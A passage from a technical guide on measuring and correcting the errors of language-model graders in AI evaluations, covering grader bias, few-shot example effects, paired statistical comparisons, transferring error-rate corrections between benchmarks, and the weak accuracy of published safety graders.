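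A grader that applies a different standard from the reference can also favour one model. On retail customer-service tasks, the reference checked only whether the database ended in the right state, and by that measure GPT-4o scored 9.0 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-6 Sol's grades put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. The company policy told agents not to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and nearly a third of GPT-6 Sol's explanations for rejecting Claude conversations that the reference had passed mentioned it. Some of those rejections may be right by the policy's standard. An evaluator has to decide which standard matters before measuring a grader's errors against it.

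The direction of the bias is hard to predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had models grade multiple-choice answers by comparing them with their own answers. Each grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it often made the same mistakes they did. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. This bias favours the weaker model, whereas the leniency Li found mostly favours the stronger one. Kim and colleagues therefore advise measuring errors for each combination of model and grader.

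### Examples in the grader's prompt

Evaluators often include a few marked examples in the grader's prompt. The balance of accepted and rejected examples can change the score even when the answers stay the same. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested this with a small grader, Llama 3.1 8B, on answers to questions about videos. They used four sets of four examples and compared the grader's marks with human marks on 200 answers from each of two datasets. Two people marked the answers, and a language model settled their disagreements. The table gives the grader's acceptance rate minus the human one, in percentage points, followed by the numbers of answers wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected:

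| Examples marked "accept" | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 4 | +1.5 (33 and 30) | +0.5 (31 and 30) |
| 2 of 4, first set | −1.0 (40 and 42) | −2.0 (35 and 39) |
| 2 of 4, second set | −1.5 (33 and 36) | +2.5 (32 and 27) |
| 3 of 4 | +29.5 (66 and 7) | +19.5 (52 and 13) |

Examples skewed towards acceptance inflated the score by 20 to 30 points, but an equal skew towards rejection did not lower it. The researchers suggest, though they did not measure this directly, that the grader already leaned towards accepting answers, so the first skew added to this tendency and the second only offset it. They tested only one skewed set in each direction, and the set that inflated scores also had a different mix of question types, so the pattern needs testing with more sets and stronger graders.

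Some pipelines give the same examples to the answering model and the grader, which can easily distort a comparison between prompts. In this pipeline, the accept-heavy set scored 82.2% on the full NExT-QA test, against 53.6% to 57.9% for the other four-example sets. It would have looked like a much better prompt for answering questions, but most of the gain came from the grader.

Balanced examples removed the inflation, but the grader was still wrong on more than a third of the NExT-QA answers. Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the labels and averaging over at least four draws of examples, because scores also varied by up to 18 points between single-example prompts.

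Instructions affect a grader's scores, as do examples. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of grader and prompt design, all of which were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate. But more detailed prompts made the graders much stricter, lowering the study's measure of leniency from 81.3% to 52.4%. Scores from two papers that used the same grader with different prompts are therefore not directly comparable.

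### Measuring the difference

The evaluator should fix the grader's version, prompt and examples before seeing the results, and use them for both sides of the comparison. Otherwise the evaluator can easily find a setup that gives the desired answer. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested 2,361 hypotheses about social-science texts with labels from 18 models. By choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt, a researcher could get a statistically significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect. Even without this kind of search, the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of all hypotheses, most often when a result was close to the significance threshold.

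Both models should answer the same questions, so that differences in difficulty cancel. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) using the HumanEval programming problems, a difference had to be about 11 points to be significant when the analysis ignored which answers were to the same question, and about 8 points when it compared the models question by question. Averaging over repeated answers to each question reduced this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. When comparing prompts, each pair consists of the same model's answers to the same question under the two prompts.

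The evaluator then needs labels for both models' answers. An exact-match anchor set makes this easy, because the same rule can mark both. The evaluator can report q1 and q0 for each model and check whether they differ. If no rule can mark the answers, a person has to label both models' answers to a random sample of the questions.

If the sample has true marks for both models, only the questions on which those marks differ affect the gap. Suppose that on 300 questions model A alone is right on 45 and model B alone on 30, a difference of 5 points. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one to each of these counts and two to the total. With x = 46/302 and y = 31/302, the 95% interval is

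(x − y) ± 1.96 · √{[x + y − (x − y)²] / 302}

which runs from −0.7 to 10.6 points, so the 300 questions don't settle which model is better.

The grader's marks on the remaining questions can make the interval narrower. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply PPI++ to the difference itself:

estimate = true difference on labelled questions + λ · (grader's difference on unlabelled questions − grader's difference on labelled questions)

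As with a single score, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the grader's errors differ between the models. Suppose that in the opening example, exactly one of the two models is right on a quarter of the questions. The grader's marks alone give B a lead of 6.0 points, with an interval of about ±3.3 that wrongly excludes zero. A person then labels both models' answers to 200 random questions and finds B ahead by 0.5 points. The grader's marks put B ahead by 6.5 points on those 200 questions and by 5.9 on the other 800. The best λ is about 0.63, so the estimate is 0.5 + 0.63 × (5.9 − 6.5) = 0.1 points. Its interval is about ±4.7, compared with ±6.9 from the labels alone.

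Real graders usually help less. On the coding tasks, Li found that adding the grader's marks to 80 labelled pairs made the interval only about 5% narrower, and that fixing λ at 1 made it wider than using no grader. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the difference between them depends on only a few tasks, and the graders were less accurate on those. For two versions that differ by 5 points overall and have different outcomes on a quarter of the tasks, Li calculates that detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about 778 labelled pairs without a grader, and still about 613 with a grader much more informative than the coding graders.

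## Using a correction on another benchmark

An evaluator can apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to a benchmark that cannot be marked by a rule, but only if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same there as on the anchor set. If either rate differs, the corrected score will usually be wrong, and the evaluator can seldom detect this from the grader's marks alone.

### When error rates carry over

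The rates carry over if the grader's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. Every correct answer then has the same chance of acceptance, whatever its subject, difficulty or format and whichever model wrote it, and the same goes for wrong answers. Graders seldom behave this way. In Fiedler's tests on MMLU-Pro, for example, Mistral Large's J for the same model's answers was 0.40 in mathematics and 0.09 in biology.

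The grader's rates can change on another benchmark even if it treats each kind of answer the same way. Suppose it rejects 95% of obviously wrong answers but only 60% of plausible wrong ones. If one in seven wrong answers is plausible, its specificity is 0.90. On a harder benchmark where four in seven are plausible, its specificity is 0.75.

This matters a great deal for the grader in the running example, which had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 on the anchor set. If it accepts 50% of the answers on a new benchmark, the corrected score is 47.1%. The true accuracy depends on what the rates really are there:

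| Sensitivity on the new benchmark | Specificity on the new benchmark | True accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 47.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 35.7% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 57.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 45.5% |

If specificity has dropped to 0.75, the corrected score is 11 points too high. The interval of ±3.4 points calculated earlier doesn't cover this error, because it accounts only for sampling error. In the last row both rates have dropped, and the corrected score is nearly right by luck.

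An evaluator who suspects that specificity could be as low as 0.75 can report a range from 36% to 47%, plus sampling error. If the errors depend on something recorded, such as the subject, it is better to correct each subject's score with that subject's own rates and then average the results, weighted by each subject's share of the new answers. This requires enough anchor answers in every subject, and it doesn't help with unrecorded features, such as how plausible a wrong answer looks.

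### Moving a correction between eight domains

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a correction fitted in one domain works in another. Each grader saw a question, a reference answer and a response, and scored the response's correctness from 0 to 1 instead of accepting or rejecting it. Afrin and Shihab treated these scores as probabilities. Such scores are calibrated if, for instance, about 80% of the responses that get 0.8 are correct.

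A correction in this setting is a formula that turns the grader's score s into a better probability. The researchers mainly compared two standard ones, both of which use the logit, log(s/(1 − s)):

- Temperature scaling divides the logit by a number T, which moves every probability towards 0.5 or away from it.
- Platt scaling replaces the logit with a·logit(s) + b, so it can also shift all the probabilities up or down.

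The eight domains had 40 questions each. Six used rule-based scoring, which matched numbers, option letters, short phrases or yes/no answers, or ran code. The other two, summarization and questions that invite common misconceptions, used word overlap with a reference for the clear cases and a small language model for the rest.

The thirteen graders were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and twelve open models with at most about 9 billion parameters. Fitting the correction in one domain and testing it in another gives 8 × 7 = 56 transfers per grader. Eight graders also marked responses from a second model, which brought the total to 1,176 transfers.

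#### Similar accuracy is a weak sign

Afrin and Shihab tested whether a correction can be trusted on a new benchmark when the tested model is about as accurate there as on the old one. They compared the accuracy gap between two domains with the change in the Brier score after Platt scaling. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

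For the eight graders in the main test, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. It fell to 0.09 on the second model's responses. A small accuracy gap is therefore little reassurance. For both sets of responses, the grader's uncorrected Brier score on 16 labelled questions from the new domain was a better predictor of its error after correction.

An example shows why the gap can mislead. Suppose half of the responses get a score of 0.25 and half get 0.75, and both scores are calibrated, so 50% of the responses are correct. In a new domain, the grader gives the same scores, but 75% of the low-scoring responses and only 25% of the high-scoring ones are correct. Accuracy is still 50%, but each score now differs by 0.5 from the fraction of its responses that are correct.

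Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a new domain without labels from it or further assumptions. For example, if all the new responses look alike and get the same score, a quarter of them might be correct, or three quarters. A method without labels has the same data in both cases, so it must give the same probability, which is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

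Accept/reject marks have the same problem, since a graded score of 50% is consistent with all four true accuracies in the table of error rates above. Grading more answers without labelling any would not show which accuracy is correct.

#### A few labels from the new domain

The harm rate is the share of transfers in which the correction made the Brier score worse than leaving the grader's scores alone. These are the results for the 448 transfers in the main test:

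| Correction | Labels used to fit it | Average change in Brier score | Harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platt scaling | 24 from one other domain | −0.052 | 0.34 |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from one other domain | −0.147 | 0.13 |
| Temperature scaling | 168 from the seven other domains | −0.163 | 0.17 |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.136 | 0.12 |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.171 | 0.09 |

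The paper's abstract compares a harm rate of 0.09 for temperature scaling with 16 new labels to one of 0.34 for Platt scaling fitted elsewhere. Much of that difference comes from the choice of scaling method. Temperature scaling has a harm rate of 0.09 with the new labels and 0.13 when fitted elsewhere, and the intervals overlap widely. New labels made a much bigger difference to Platt scaling, which can more easily fit peculiarities of the original domain.

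Stronger graders benefited less from a correction fitted on another benchmark. For the four graders with 7 to 9 billion parameters that the researchers added later, Platt scaling fitted on another benchmark made the scores worse in 55% of transfers. It also made Claude's scores worse on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain never did. Claude is only one grader, so this suggests a trend but doesn't establish it.

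These harm rates don't show how often a Rogan–Gladen correction would fail, because calibrated probabilities depend on the share of correct answers, whereas the correction allows that share to change. In the running example, 64% of all answers in the anchor set were correct, as were 94% of the accepted answers. If only 47.1% of the new answers are correct and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the share of accepted answers that are correct drops from 94% to 89%. A calibration formula fitted on the anchor set would then be wrong, but the Rogan–Gladen correction would still work.

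Another method in the study makes an assumption closer to Rogan–Gladen's. It assumes that correct responses and wrong responses each keep the same distribution of scores across the two domains, and that only the share of correct responses changes. It estimates the new share from unlabelled scores. This reduced the error on artificial data built to fit the assumption. But on the real domains it was the only method that increased the average Brier score (by 0.023, with an interval that includes zero), and its harm rate was 0.49.

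The method had only 16 unlabelled scores per transfer, so sampling error may explain part of the failure. Still, the result does not support the assumption that a grader's errors stay the same between domains as different as mathematics and summarisation.

Afrin and Shihab also tried giving more weight to questions that resemble those in the new domain. This worked in an artificial test where the domains overlapped. A simple text classifier could tell the real domains' questions apart almost perfectly, so there were no similar questions to favour and the weighting had almost no effect.

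Each transfer was tested on only 24 questions, and two small models wrote all the responses, so only the averages are informative. Better probabilities didn't always lead to better verdicts. When the researchers accepted every response with a probability of at least 0.5, Platt scaling fitted on other domains cut the share they accepted from 74% to 37% and raised the average loss from their decisions.

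### What changes a grader's errors

#### Subject and answer format

Numbers with units can turn an accurate grader into a lenient one. Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, checked 100 marks by hand for each combination of grader and benchmark below. HotPotQA asks questions that require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, and GSM8K contains school word problems. All the graders had the gold answers:

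| Grader | Benchmark | False acceptances | False rejections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 27B | HotPotQA | 4% | 1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | GSM8K | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | GSM8K | 0% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | GSM8K | 4% | 0% |

Every grading error on GSM8K involved units. Gemma accepted answers that the researchers considered wrong, while GPT-4o rejected answers they considered right. The grading prompt for mathematics may have contributed, since it told the grader that "10" and "$10" are equivalent, while the prompt for HotPotQA told the grader to rely only on the answer key.

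The percentages appear to be shares of all 100 marks. If so, and if 70 of the 100 answers on each benchmark were correct, Gemma's specificity would be 26/30, or 0.87, on HotPotQA and 15/30, or 0.50, on GSM8K. The GSM8K score based on Gemma's marks would be 85%. Correcting it with the HotPotQA rates would give 84%, still 14 points above the true score of 70%.

An evaluator with two anchored benchmarks can run this kind of trial before correcting a third, by correcting the score on one with the rates from the other and comparing the result with the known accuracy. A large error is a strong warning against correcting the third benchmark this way, but a small error is only mildly encouraging because the third benchmark may differ in other ways.

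#### Ambiguous answers

A grader with high average accuracy can also mark a small group of answers badly. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, the 60 combinations of grader and prompt design were given the gold answers and marked 600 responses to difficult questions. Their average accuracy was 96.5% overall but 64.4% on the 47 responses that the researchers called ambiguous. Those 47 were 8% of the responses but accounted for 79% of the mistakes, most of which were false acceptances.

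The graders' accuracy also varied far more on the ambiguous answers. Overall, the least accurate grader was right 94.1% of the time and the most accurate was right 97.9% of the time. On the ambiguous answers, the same two were right 33.7% and 81.4% of the time, and the other eight fell between 60% and 73%.

Some of this contrast follows from the definitions. An answer counted as ambiguous if fewer than 90% of the combinations agreed on it, so average accuracy on this group couldn't have reached 90%. For the other 553 answers, the majority verdict was counted as correct, which raises the graders' measured accuracy.

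The proportion of ambiguous answers affects the graders' overall accuracy. Their average accuracy on unambiguous answers was about 99%. If a quarter of the answers on another benchmark were ambiguous, and the graders were as accurate on each kind of answer as they were here, their overall accuracy would drop to about 90%. Exact-match rules work best on clear answers, so an anchor set scored with them may well contain a smaller proportion of ambiguous answers than the benchmark the evaluator wants to correct.

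#### Newer models and unfamiliar questions

Some evaluators train a small model to grade. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such graders judge answers from newer models. The graders had to pick the correct response from a pair in which only one was right according to the gold answer. They learned from pairs written by older models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard mathematics problems. They were then tested on pairs from stronger, mostly newer models, which solved 42% to 50%.

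Accuracy dropped in all nine combinations of base model and training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Accuracy on the stronger models' responses rose in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, when the graders were trained on those responses instead. This fits Li's finding that untrained graders more often accepted failed code fixes from stronger agents. Error rates measured on last year's models may therefore be too low for this year's.

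Singh and colleagues also tested the graders on new responses to questions they had and hadn't seen in training. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points. If a grader's training data included the anchor questions, the error rates measured on them could understate its errors on other benchmarks. The study covers only trained graders that compare pairs of responses, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for a general-purpose model that marks single answers.

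#### A new version of the grader

A correction can also go out of date on the same benchmark when the grader is replaced by a newer model. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 Portuguese exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average score changed clearly in all five comparisons between an older and a newer model. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points, and moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. The smallest change was a drop of 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus.

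These are essay scores, not correct/incorrect marks, so the changes don't translate directly into sensitivity and specificity. But they show that a new version of a familiar model may not grade to the same standard. Evaluators can't always keep using the old version either, since one of the 12 models became unavailable during the study.

Re-scoring a fixed set of essays is an inexpensive check. With 20 essays, Sunkavalli could detect each of the four larger changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays. An evaluator with an anchor set can do the same by having the new version of the grader re-mark the saved answers. This needs no new labels, but it will probably take more answers, because correct/incorrect marks carry less information than scores out of 1,000.

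If the standard has changed, adding or subtracting a constant may not correct the scores. On two of four sets of English essays, the models graded better essays more strictly, and on a third they graded them more leniently. The size of the error also differed greatly between sets. Llama 3.3 70B scored the Portuguese essays above the human reference by 3% of the scale, but scored the English sets below human raters by 4% to 28%. The language and the rubric also changed, as they often do between benchmarks.

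### Checking the rates with new labels

Labelling a random sample of the new answers is the most direct way to test whether the rates have changed. In the running example, specificity was 0.90 on the anchor set's 360 wrong answers. If it has dropped to 0.75 on the new benchmark, a labelled sample containing about 50 wrong answers is enough to detect the drop roughly 80% of the time. With a true accuracy of 35.7%, finding 50 wrong answers means labelling about 80 answers.

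Smaller changes are much harder to detect. A drop to 0.85 would put the corrected score about 3 points too high, but detecting it as often would take well over a thousand labelled wrong answers. A test that finds no significant change therefore doesn't show that the correction is safe to use.

Afrin and Shihab ran into the same problem with a formal test that rejected a correction if labels showed that its error exceeded a set tolerance. With the labels available in their real domains, the test never rejected a correction. In simulations with 1,024 labels from the new domain, it rejected only 13% of the harmful corrections.

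The new labels are usually more useful for estimating the score directly. Suppose the evaluator labels 80 of the 2,000 new answers at random and combines them with the grader's marks using PPI++. If specificity has dropped to 0.75, this would give an interval of about ±8 points around an estimate that is right on average. The correction estimated on the anchor set has an interval of ±3.4 points, but its estimate is 11 points too high.

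The borrowed correction is a better choice when the two benchmarks closely match in subject, answer format and difficulty, and when the grader, its prompt and the tested model are the same. It is also useful if the evaluator can't label any of the new answers, provided the report states the assumption and gives the range of results for other plausible rates.

### Traits that have no gold answer

Some evaluations measure traits such as harmfulness, politeness or helpfulness, which can't be scored against an answer key. Applying error rates from factual questions to these evaluations is the largest extrapolation, because deciding whether "35" matches the key has little in common with deciding whether a response gives real help to someone planning a crime.

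For harmfulness, the errors can be very large. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four published safety graders with 6,642 human labels on responses to harmful requests, many of which used techniques meant to get past a model's safeguards. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the graders' overall accuracy was about 51% to 59%, where guessing would give 50%. That is a Youden's J of about 0.02 to 0.18.

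These figures probably overstate the errors on an ordinary mix of responses. People labelled only responses that another grader had flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that are easy to mark. Under their definition, a response could also count as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work, so a grader that checks for usable instructions would disagree with some of their labels.

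Suppose that 22% of the responses in a safety evaluation are harmful, and that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.59, at the upper end of what the audit found. The grader would flag 45% of the responses. An evaluator who corrected this using the sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.90 from factual questions would report 41%, almost twice the true figure. Knowing the right rates wouldn't help much, because the correction magnifies every sampling error more than fivefold when J is 0.18.

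An anchor set can still expose a bad grader. If the program that reads the verdicts confuses "correct" with "incorrect", or if the grader accepts nearly everything, factual questions will reveal the fault, which is likely to affect the safety evaluation too. But the anchor task must require some of the same skills as the real task, because a grader that fails at olympiad mathematics may still recognise a dangerous response.

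Clear examples of the trait itself are a more relevant test of a grader. For harmfulness, the evaluator could collect plain refusals and responses that comply fully with dangerous requests, and have people confirm which are harmful. A grader that flags the refusals or passes the dangerous responses is unsuitable.

A grader can pass this test and still be inaccurate on difficult cases, because the test leaves them out. Even when given the gold answers, graders were far less accurate on ambiguous factual answers than on clear ones. In a safety evaluation, the difficult cases include partial compliance, fictional framing and instructions with warnings attached, and people may disagree about how to grade them.

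To estimate the grader's errors on these cases, the evaluator needs people to label a random sample of the evaluation's own responses under a written definition. The sample should include responses that the grader did not flag, because labels on flagged responses alone can't show how many harmful responses the grader missed.
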